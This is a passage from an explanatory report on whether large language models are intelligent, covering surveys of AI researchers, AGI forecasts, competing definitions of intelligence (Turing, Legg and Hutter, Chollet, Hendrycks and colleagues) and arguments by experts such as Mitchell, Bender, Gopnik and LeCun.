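- Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reported that the "vast majority" of members thought neural networks alone would not reach human level, and that most thought a heavy dose of an older kind of AI would be necessary. That older kind is symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols. The nearest figure in the chapter on reasoning is 61.8%, the share who thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. Another 38.2% thought a quarter or less would do.
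- Fortune (2025) carried a more careful story from the news agency AFP. It quoted Yann LeCun's opinion that "just scaling up LLMs" will not lead to human-level AI, and added that a majority of academics in the field appeared to support him.

LeCun's statement and AFP's summary are both about human-level AI, not about whether chatbots have any intelligence.

### Why LLMs could be intelligent even if scaling does not lead to AGI

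A researcher can consistently think that LLMs are intelligent to some degree and that making them bigger will not produce a system that matches people in every area.

Someone could reasonably hold both opinions for several reasons. More data and computing power may not supply the missing abilities. The AAAI panel's complaints about current systems included poor long-term planning, an inability to keep learning, and the lack of a structured memory for particular events, according to The Decoder. These are large gaps in a system meant to match a person, but many people with severe amnesia are plainly intelligent even though they can't form lasting new memories of events either. Scaling could also stop before AGI because developers run out of human-written text or money, however intelligent the models have become by then.

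In Michael and colleagues' survey of NLP researchers, 57% of respondents regarded recent large-scale models as significant steps towards AGI, but only 17% thought that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP. So at least about 40% thought that the models were real progress towards general intelligence and that scaling would not be enough even for their own field.

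Someone could also believe that today's LLMs have no intelligence but that much larger ones will. We therefore can't infer what people think about present models from their answers about scaling.

The AAAI result could turn out to be right even if language models are not the "dead end" that its keenest promoters take them to be. If someone eventually builds an AGI from an LLM and several techniques invented after the survey, the 76% will have been correct that scaling alone was not enough. People can also reasonably disagree about whether reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which was still new in March 2025, counts as a "current approach".

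### Whether AI systems have experiences

Dreksler and colleagues count a system as having subjective experience if it perceives or feels things from its own point of view, which includes seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain. This is close to what most people mean by consciousness. Each respondent saw one of two versions of the forecasting question, so the probabilities in the table come from only part of the sample.

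The median researcher gave a probability of 1% that any AI system in May 2024 had experiences. Of the surveys discussed here, this result comes closest to agreement on a negative answer. But the mean was 12.5%. If half of the respondents gave 1% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 24%, which is too high to be a confident denial. The researchers were far more open to the possibility that later systems will have experiences. Their median probability that AI systems will *never* have them was 10%.

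These answers bear on intelligence only for someone who thinks that intelligence requires experience, and only 35% of the researchers that Højer and colleagues surveyed considered consciousness relevant to intelligence. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether an AI system would need subjective experience to perform at human level in various roles. Most of the American public thought that it would to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. The majority of AI researchers did not select experience as necessary for any capability on the list.

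### Forecasts of human-level machines

The forecasting surveys set standards that no human could meet. AI Impacts asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute required AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, including law, accounting and translation. A forecast that machines will meet one of these standards in 2047 or 2050 therefore implies nothing about whether they are intelligent now.

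The institute also asked superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events of all kinds. Their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Their own survey, in June and July 2024, had 4,260 usable responses, far more than any of the others. It was mainly about risks and benefits but also covered whether AGI is inevitable. Tech Brew (2025) gives what appears to be the result: 51% said that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, 24% disagreed and the rest were neutral. The question had no date, so a respondent who expected AGI in 2300 could agree. So could a respondent who thought that scaling up current methods won't produce AGI but expected somebody to invent better ones.

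When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them most about AI, one replied that people fail to see that "current AI is not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods". At least one expert therefore agrees with the popular claim. The reply fell under public misunderstanding of AI, which accounted for 5.4% of the worries, but others in that category may have had different misunderstandings in mind.

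### When agreement among experts is evidence

Agreement among experts supports a claim to the extent that they would have been unlikely to agree if it were false. This is more likely when they answered the same question, judged independently, know the subject, and have judged similar matters well in the past.

Answers to the AI Impacts survey depended heavily on the exact wording of the question. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked the same about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be about the same. If such similar questions can produce answers 69 years apart, answers about understanding, AGI and experience are unlikely to combine into a single verdict on intelligence. The five surveys in the table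 support several different claims, most of which rest on only one survey.

Independence matters because people who share a source of error add little to one another's testimony. Suppose that *n* experts each make a judgement, that their errors are equally large, and that the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ. Averaging their judgements is then as good as averaging those of only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

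fully independent experts. With 475 experts and a correlation of just 0.1, this comes to about 10, and no number of extra experts with the same correlation would raise it above 10. The figure of 0.1 is only an illustration, as nobody has measured the correlation. But AI researchers read the same papers and try the same chatbots, so it is unlikely to be zero.

Researchers may also copy what they take to be the general opinion. Michael and colleagues worried about this, and found one case in which respondents misjudged that opinion: they guessed that 47% of their colleagues believed scaling could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but the true figure was 17%. This is mild evidence that respondents formed their own views, because those who rejected that claim thought about half their colleagues disagreed with them, so they were not simply following an apparent consensus.

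Which expertise is relevant depends on the question. People who train LLMs are well placed to say whether another tenfold increase in computing power is likely to help, but they have no special authority on whether a text-only system could understand language, which is partly a question for philosophers and linguists, or on whether it has experiences. AI researchers seem to accept this. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, most of them rated input from neuroscientists and psychologists, as well as from technical AI researchers, as very or extremely important for deciding whether an AI system has subjective experience.

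O'Donovan and colleagues cite work in the sociology of technology suggesting that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. This may explain why the claim that all experts agree is more common in online comments than in surveys of experts.

Experts have a poor record so far of forecasting AI progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. AI Impacts' respondents predicted in the 2022 survey that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, but in the 2023 survey they moved the date to 2047. AI Impacts invited authors from more conferences the second time, but the newcomers' opinions were similar to the others', so the change in the sample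 can't explain much of the shift. The arrival of systems like ChatGPT presumably changed people's minds. Forecasts that move by thirteen years between one annual survey and the next are not worth much, though the researchers deserve credit for revising them.

Despite this record, experts could still be right that LLMs are not intelligent. Someone who predicted in 1990 that no computer would beat the world chess champion before 2010 would have been wrong, since IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. But that person could still have been right that chess computers are not intelligent, because the mistake was about the speed of progress and not about what intelligence is.

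It would be different if the prediction had come with the argument that no computer will beat the chess champion because that takes intelligence and computers have none. After a computer won in 1997, anyone who had made that argument would have to give up one of its two premises. Most people gave up the premise that winning at chess takes intelligence, which was reasonable.

The same distinction applies to sceptics about LLMs. If a researcher denies that LLMs are intelligent because the models have no experiences, no mathematics score can refute that opinion, and a poor record of predicting such scores hardly counts against it. But if the reason is that LLMs cannot reason or cope with new problems, people can test that claim, and a researcher who repeatedly expects models to fail when they succeed has probably misjudged what they can do. Most of the researchers that Højer and colleagues surveyed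 counted those abilities as relevant to intelligence, and a record of underestimating the models weakens the case of a sceptic who relies on them.

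## How researchers define intelligence

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by surveying how people use the words. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he called the question itself "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed a game to replace it. Later researchers have mostly gone back to defining intelligence, and a language model can do well by one of their definitions and badly by another.

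### Turing's game

Turing started from a party game in which a man and a woman send typed answers to a judge in another room, and the man tries to pass himself off as the woman. Turing asked whether a computer could play the man's part well, with a human as the other player. He predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of telling which was which after five minutes of questions. He also thought that by then people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

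Rapaport (2026) explains in *Has AI Succeeded?* that Turing replaced a question about intelligence rather than answering it. The replacement also has gaps, because the result depends heavily on the judge. Rapaport borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Someone who chats with a program about recipes may notice nothing odd, while an expert who knows the usual faults of such programs may expose it in a minute. Turing seems to have meant something closer to probing, since he compared the game to an oral examination, which can show whether a student has understood a subject or "learnt it parrot fashion".

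Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, object that the imitation game tests for humanness rather than intelligence. To pass, a machine has to make typing errors and pretend to be bad at arithmetic, neither of which takes much intelligence. In one such contest, a judge mistook a human player for a machine because the player knew too much about Shakespeare.

### Seventy definitions and a formula

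Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition of intelligence that would also suit machines. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* lists the definitions they gathered: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Some are hard to reconcile. V. A. C. Henmon's 1921 definition includes knowledge a person already has, whereas Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". Edwin Boring said in 1923 that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure.

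But Legg and Hutter thought that many of the definitions said the same thing in different words. Most describe a property that an individual has when dealing with its surroundings, and that helps it reach goals even when the goals or surroundings change. They summed this up in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The summary doesn't mention reasoning, planning or learning, which Legg and Hutter treat as means to success, since an agent without them would do badly in some environments. Knowledge alone, such as a library contains, doesn't count as intelligence.

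They then turned the summary into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in the set *E*

- *π* is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in view of everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get. Chess is an environment, and so is a game of guessing how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins.
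- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will do.
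- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The factor 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. A chess computer that gets the full reward in one environment of 30 bits, and nothing elsewhere, scores 2^(−30), or about a billionth. A crude learning program that gets a tenth of the reward in one environment of 10 bits, and nothing elsewhere, scores about a ten-thousandth, roughly 100,000 times as much. These bit counts are invented, but Legg and Hutter likewise conclude that, by their measure, IBM's Deep Blue is less intelligent than a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

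Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor. The weights largely decide who scores well. Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know how well a person would score. Human brains are specialised for information from human senses, and some learning programs might score as high. If so, the formula may measure something worth knowing, but it isn't what most people mean by intelligence when they argue about chatbots.

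Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because nobody can calculate *K* in general. Proving that a program is the shortest one that describes an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those never stop running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. Finding a program that works therefore only shows that *K* is no greater than that program's length. *K* also depends somewhat on the programming language, and changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher.

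*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable": estimates can approach the true value, but nobody can know how close they are. A practical test must use a sample of environments and a rougher measure of complexity. Legg and Hutter don't regard this as a fault in the definition. They point out that mathematicians can define a random sequence precisely, although no finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random.

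### How fast a system learns

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He thinks that measuring skill itself is a mistake, because developers can make a system excellent at one task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge, and the system may still fail at the next task.

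This requires him to control for two things. One is the system's priors, meaning what it knows before it starts on the task. The other is its experience, meaning the practice or data it gets along the way. He also takes account of how different the task is from anything the system has met, which he calls generalization difficulty. Without its weights and technicalities, his formula gives a system credit for each task it masters in proportion to

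generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and then averages over a range of tasks. Suppose that two people pass the same Italian exam after a year of lessons. One already spoke Spanish and the other spoke only Finnish. Their skill is the same, but the Finnish speaker did more with less. Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute them exactly either. ARC is his practical substitute, and he designed it to need only knowledge close to what people are born with.

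Legg and Hutter had already argued against making efficiency part of the definition. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. That is a good objection to counting brain size or computing power, but Chollet's main concern is how much data a system needs, and Legg and Hutter's formula also favours fast learners, because they start collecting rewards sooner. The two definitions differ mainly over priors, the knowledge a system starts with. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent with all its knowledge built in is as intelligent as one that worked everything out in an afternoon, provided that it does equally well from then on.

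*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. A retired judge who takes months to learn a new phone may still give excellent advice, and few people would say she was no longer intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied to one class of abstract puzzle may only measure aptitude for those puzzles, while definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially.

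### A checklist of human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) start from people, the one uncontroversial example of general intelligence. They define AGI as an AI that has the full range of a well-educated adult's mental abilities and is at least as good at using them. The paper's more than 30 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of LLMs, so people who disagree about the models can still agree on a definition of AGI.

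To make the definition measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed it from a century of test results by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from the theory, give each one 10 points, and set tasks for each like those in tests for humans. They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

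| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
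| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Ten of the 30 points that separate the models are for seeing and hearing, so the totals exaggerate how much better GPT-5 was at thinking. The rise in reasoning from 0 to 7 is more relevant to whether LLMs are intelligent. The researchers assigned these grades themselves and accept that other people might grade differently. GPT-5 is no longer a recent model.

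The zeros for memory storage have attracted the most criticism. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that retains nothing from one session to the next can be generally intelligent, yet under equal weights it loses only 10 points for this. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that averaging lets strength in one area hide a complete absence of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

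It is hard to find a better way to combine the ten scores. If one multiplied them and took the tenth root, a zero in any area would make the total zero, so GPT-5 and a person with severe amnesia would both score zero. The actual total measures distance from a demanding human standard. A score of 100% requires mastery in all ten areas, which many people with degrees would not achieve, so 57% does not mean that GPT-5 is "57% intelligent".

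### Human standards and ideal ones

In their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sort definitions of AI by whether they concern thinking or behaviour, and by whether the standard is humans or an ideal of rationality. Krafft, Young and colleagues used this scheme in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020) to find out which definitions AI researchers prefer.

In a first survey in 2019, 18 of the 98 researchers wrote a definition, and 72% of these definitions used an ideal standard. That is a very small sample, and the two people who classified the definitions initially agreed on only 56% of them. A second survey that year asked 86 researchers to choose from ready-made definitions. Of these researchers, 65% chose one with an ideal standard, such as the European Commission's, which refers to analysing an environment and acting to achieve specific goals. When asked directly,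 66% said ideal thinking or behaviour mattered most. In policy documents, by contrast, 57% of definitions compared machines with people.

These were definitions of AI, the field and its products, not of intelligence. In the first survey, 93% agreed at least somewhat that Apple's voice assistant Siri was an AI technology, and 60% agreed about the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. It is unlikely that everyone in that 60% considered the Roomba intelligent in any demanding sense. Still, the preference for ideal standards is relevant to the popular claim about LLMs, because one can check whether a system reaches its goals or reasons validly without knowing how people do it.

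### Whether there is one thing to define

Some researchers doubt that any definition will work, because they think the word covers many separate capacities. Among psychologists, Louis Thurstone proposed seven primary abilities, and J. P. Guilford proposed 120, later 150. Howard Gardner argued that musical, spatial, linguistic and other abilities are separate enough to count as different intelligences.

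The main evidence on the other side is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman attributed this to a general factor, *g*, and many psychologists now accept a hierarchy with *g* at the top and more specialised abilities below. But this correlation was found in people and need not hold for machines. Someone who is quick at mental arithmetic probably also has a good vocabulary, but a pocket calculator can do arithmetic without any vocabulary. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage.

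Something like *g* may nevertheless exist among AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which found that many of the systems' capabilities correlate highly with the computing power used in their initial training. So models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others, which makes it reasonable to call one model more intelligent than another. It is much less clear that a single scale can rank a model against a person when their strengths are so different.

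The word's history is another reason to distrust it. Alfred Binet designed his 1905 test, a set of 30 short tasks such as counting coins and comparing weights, for children with learning problems. Lewis Terman adapted it for Americans, and the US army later used related tests to sort recruits. Terman also supported eugenics, the movement to "improve" the population by controlling who had children, and eugenicists used low scores to argue for sterilising people. On this view, "intelligence" became a scientific term largely because it was useful for ranking people, and it may not name a real quantity that machines could also have. At least one respondent to the survey by Højer and colleagues objected to the word on such grounds.

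This history is a good reason to be suspicious of a single scale. The tests do measure something, since scores predict how well people will do in school. But the history doesn't support the claim that LLMs lack intelligence. If intelligence doesn't exist, or isn't one thing, then that claim is as confused as its opposite, and we should ask about particular abilities instead.

### One system and four verdicts

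A system could know the contents of every textbook and do standard exams and routine office work better than most professionals, but still learn slowly. It might need 10,000 rounds to master a card game that a child learns in ten.

In Turing's game, it would probably fool a judge who only wanted to chat, but a judge who taught it the card game and then asked it to play would soon realize it was a machine.

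A system that knows law and chemistry but learns slowly would probably score lower on Legg and Hutter's formula than a fast learner that starts with no knowledge. The formula gives most of its weight to simple environments that no textbook describes, and the system would miss rewards in them while it was still learning. Its knowledge would help only in environments so complex that the formula gives them little weight.

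François Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it needs. By this definition, a language model that needed a thousand times as much experience as a child to learn a game would do very badly. High exam marks wouldn't make up for this if the model had already read all the textbooks.

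The checklist by Hendrycks and colleagues is more lenient. If the system got no points for storing new memories (worth 10), working out hidden principles (4) or inferring rules from feedback (1), and full marks for the rest, it would score 85%, which is short of AGI but far above GPT-5's score.

Two researchers could therefore agree about everything this system did and still disagree about whether it was intelligent. Further experiments wouldn't resolve the disagreement until they agreed on a definition. Most of the researchers Højer and colleagues surveyed considered generalization and adaptability relevant to intelligence, so they would presumably agree with Chollet about this system.

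### What "real" adds

People who grant that a chatbot does clever things often deny that it has *real* intelligence. They may mean that it works in the wrong way. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in a table of stored answers. Most people would deny that this machine was intelligent, however well it talked. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care how an agent works as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments, but then they are not defining what these people mean by intelligence.

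Block's example shows that some mechanisms don't count as intelligent, but it doesn't show which ones do. An LLM is not a lookup table like Block's. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible passages of just 20 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and GPT-3 had only 175 billion weights. Most of those passages are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to store. The network therefore has to compute its replies, which leaves open whether that computation is intelligent.

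Others use "real" to mean conscious. Legg and Hutter say consciousness matters for their purposes only if it makes a measurable difference to performance, in which case their formula already accounts for it. That won't satisfy someone who cares about consciousness for its own sake. Only a few of the collected definitions mention awareness or biology. James Drever's definition, from a dictionary of psychology, requires an individual to be aware "however dimly" of how its behaviour relates to an objective.

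"Real" can also mean "a lot of", as when someone says a lawyer makes real money and a teacher doesn't. A sceptic of this kind accepts that LLMs have some intelligence but thinks it isn't enough to deserve the word. This disagreement is about where to draw a line, and better models could end it.

Asking people what would change their view can show which meaning of intelligence they have in mind. Rapaport thinks the answer matters less than whether people *treat* LLMs as intelligent, since that leads them to believe what the programs tell them. He is right about the social effects, but someone deciding whether to trust a model with an unfamiliar problem needs to know what it can do, which they can't learn from how other people treat it.

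### Moving goalposts and hopeful names

Defenders of AI have long complained of an "AI effect", in which critics raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. According to the historian Pamela McCorduck, each time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said that it wasn't thinking. Krafft and colleagues quote John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." The complaint has some merit. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, another founder, defined AI as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Playing chess met that definition, but hardly anyone now regards a chess program as intelligent.

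Chollet argues that because nobody is born knowing chess, a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. That person could have used the same ability to learn other things. A machine may have acquired the skill in another way, so playing chess well doesn't show that it could learn other things too. Critics were therefore right to drop chess as a test for machines.

The reply is weaker against a system with many skills than against one that only plays chess, because each skill becomes harder to explain away as a special case. A critic who makes this reply must also say in advance what would count as intelligence. Chollet does this when he says that no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range. A critic who names such a test, sees a machine pass it fairly, and then asks for another without finding any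 fault in the first can fairly be accused of moving the goalposts.

Critics make the opposite complaint, that researchers name programs after the abilities they hope to produce. The computer scientist Drew McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" in a 1976 paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He wrote that a programmer who labels part of a program UNDERSTAND may fool other people and above all himself. He recommended that the programmer call it something like G0034 and then see whether he could persuade anyone that it understood. One of his examples was the General Problem Solver, an early program that he considered a rather stupid puzzle solver. Developers now sell "reasoning models", and a buyer could easily take the name as proof that the models reason.

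Developers are sometimes right to borrow a human word. Rapaport notes that when Turing used the word "computer" in 1936 he meant a person who did calculations, and that by 1950 he was writing about digital computers as well as human ones. Nobody now objects to saying that a laptop computes. The word was justified because the machines did the same job and anyone could check their sums. McDermott's own remedy, giving a program a meaningless name, supports the same conclusion about a reasoning model. If its developers renamed it G0034, its proofs would be just as valid, and a sceptic would still have to explain how it produced them.

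## What named experts argue, for and against

Surveys record what researchers think of language models but seldom why. Experts give their reasons in papers, essays and interviews. Counting the experts on each side is not a reliable way to measure how common each view is, because editors and journalists look for people with strong opinions.

### A field that stopped agreeing

Mitchell and Krakauer write in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023) that AI researchers used to agree that machines didn't understand the data they processed. A face-recognition program, for example, can pick out a face without knowing that faces are parts of bodies. LLMs ended this agreement. Some researchers credited the models with real understanding because of their conversation and test scores, and critics accused the doubters of "AI denialism". Others replied that the models had learned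 the form of language but had no experience of the world it describes, so an LLM can use the word "tickle" correctly without ever having felt a tickle.

Mitchell and her co-author David Krakauer, who studies the evolution of intelligence, thought the dispute came down to a few questions:

- Is it a category mistake to speak of understanding in a system that only associates words with other words?
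- Do the models form concepts like ours, even without physical experience, and do bigger models form better ones?
- If they don't, can an enormous number of statistical correlations do the same job as concepts?

Mitchell and Krakauer use "concept" to mean a compact mental model of what causes what. Ptolemy could predict where the planets would be by adding circles to circles, while Newton explained the same movements with gravity and a few laws of motion. Mitchell and Krakauer think people seek something like Newton's theory when they try to understand things, and that the LLMs of 2023 showed only limited signs of this kind of understanding. They also suggested that the models might have a new, non-human kind of understanding, suited to problems that require vast amounts of recorded knowledge.

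The disagreement remains, although the models have changed a great deal since then. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, describes the field as deeply divided over whether a model understands what it reads and writes. Mitchell still maintains that AI doesn't think or reason as people do, most recently in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

### Whether text alone can teach meaning

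The best-known argument that LLMs lack understanding derives from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person uses the rules to return fluent answers without understanding a word. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared the person's situation to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

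Two computational linguists, Bender and Koller, later turned this into an argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, so understanding a sentence requires getting from the words to the intention. Because text contains the words but not the intentions, they conclude that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, however large it becomes.

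They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it notices which messages tend to follow which, and eventually it starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk easily. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) retells the harder cases, in which A asks how to build a coconut catapult or what to do about a bear. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or bears are, and A may become suspicious.

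The story contains a prediction that the octopus will give itself away and a judgment that it understood nothing even while it was doing well. The prediction has not held up well for LLMs, since current chatbots answer questions about catapults and bears quite sensibly. They have an advantage over the octopus because they have learned from the writing of millions of people, while it overheard only two.

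The octopus argument depends on how meaning is defined, not on how well chatbots perform, so better chatbots can't refute it. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts the argument under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not all. If meaning is a relation between language and things outside language, a system exposed only to language has no access to it. But Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, distinguished a word's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that an LLM could capture something like sense even if it lacks reference. Most people who talk about Julius Caesar also know him only from texts, though unlike the octopus, they have met other people.

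Another reply is that text is more than form because, as *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) points out, people wrote it while dealing with the world, and it carries traces of what they dealt with. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) tested this idea. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and an image model does the same for pictures. The researchers used some matched words and pictures to fit a simple mathematical map from one set of lists to the other, then checked whether it worked for others. If text had taught the language model nothing about how things in the world resemble each other, the map should have failed on the new words. Instead, the researchers found that the two kinds of model converge towards a similar geometry, and concluded that some reference can be learned from text alone.

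This result bears directly on a second thought experiment by Bender and Koller, in which a system learns from text and from photographs with nothing to connect them. They expected the system to be unable to say how many dogs in a picture were jumping. The result makes their expectation less obviously right, but it doesn't quite refute their octopus argument, because the researchers had to supply matched pairs to fit the map, and the octopus was never shown a coconut paired with the word "coconut".

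*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a mathematical result by Merrill and colleagues that partly supports each side. If every expression in a language has the same value wherever it occurs, a learner that sees statements that certain expressions are equal can work out enough to handle the expressions as if it knew their meanings. Arithmetic meets this condition, since "2 + 3" is always 5. The guarantee doesn't hold for English, because "I am hungry" can be true when one person says it and false when another does.

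People who find the octopus thought experiment convincing may also be assuming what they want to prove. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that the thought experiment is most convincing if only causal contact with the world can give a word its content. Even if that is true, the argument concerns systems that learn from text alone. Whether training on images gives a chatbot enough contact with the world is a separate question.

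### The mind that readers imagine

Bender also argues that we make sense of a text by imagining somebody who meant something by it, and that we do this out of habit even when nobody did. Some users of Eliza, a very simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, believed it understood them, and researchers call this kind of mistake the Eliza effect. In 2021 Bender and her co-authors called LLMs "stochastic parrots", a slogan for sceptics that describes systems joining pieces of language according to probability, without reference to meaning.

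The Eliza effect is a good reason to distrust anyone's impression that a chatbot understands them. It doesn't explain correct answers, because a broken program won't run however generously someone reads it. In the training that DeepSeek described, a simple program checked each answer, so the result didn't depend on anyone's impression of the model.

Bender (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) also rejects the field's name. John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label in the 1950s that would tie together diverse projects and appeal to a funder, and in her view the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Today it covers protein-folding software, chess programs, face matching and chatbots. She is right that success in one of these says little about the others. But the variety of technologies the term covers doesn't tell us whether language models are intelligent.

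### Language models as a way of passing on culture

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, and the political scientist Henry Farrell argue with colleagues that LLMs are a cultural and social technology. In The Yale Review, Mitchell explains that this view groups LLMs with writing, the printing press, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all give people access to what others have worked out. On this view, asking whether an LLM is intelligent is like asking whether a library is intelligent.

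Gopnik calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. She doubts that any mind could be good at everything, because her research suggests that children learn fast but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. She expects similar trade-offs in machines.

Mitchell points out that money is at stake in the choice of metaphor for AI. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, defended training AI on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person who reads textbooks and then creates new knowledge. That defence would be hard to make if AI were compared to a library, which has to buy its books.

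The obvious objection to comparing a language model to a library is that a library can't answer a question nobody has answered. According to Nautilus, a 23-year-old amateur named Liam Price used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model came up with the main idea, and leading mathematicians checked it. Defenders of the cultural view can say that the model recombined published techniques, though much good human mathematics also leans towards known techniques. A commenter in a philosophers' discussion on Leiter Reports, *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), gave the defenders some support. Citing a paper on several such solutions, the commenter said that they fell between known techniques and new ones but leaned towards the known.

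Something can pass on culture and also be intelligent, like a good schoolteacher. Gopnik and Farrell are right that LLMs get their knowledge from people, but that doesn't mean LLMs can only pass it on.

### LeCun on the missing model of the physical world

LeCun argues that LLMs do well because language is easy and the physical world is hard. He observed that we have systems that pass the bar exam and write code, but no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere (reported in Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He thinks the systems lack a world model, which would let them predict the consequences of an action before taking it. Without such predictions, a system can't compare possible actions, so it can't plan.

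LeCun wants machines to learn world models from video by predicting events at the level of objects and concepts rather than individual pixels. For example, anyone can predict that a cup falling off a table will probably break, even though nobody can predict where each splinter will land.

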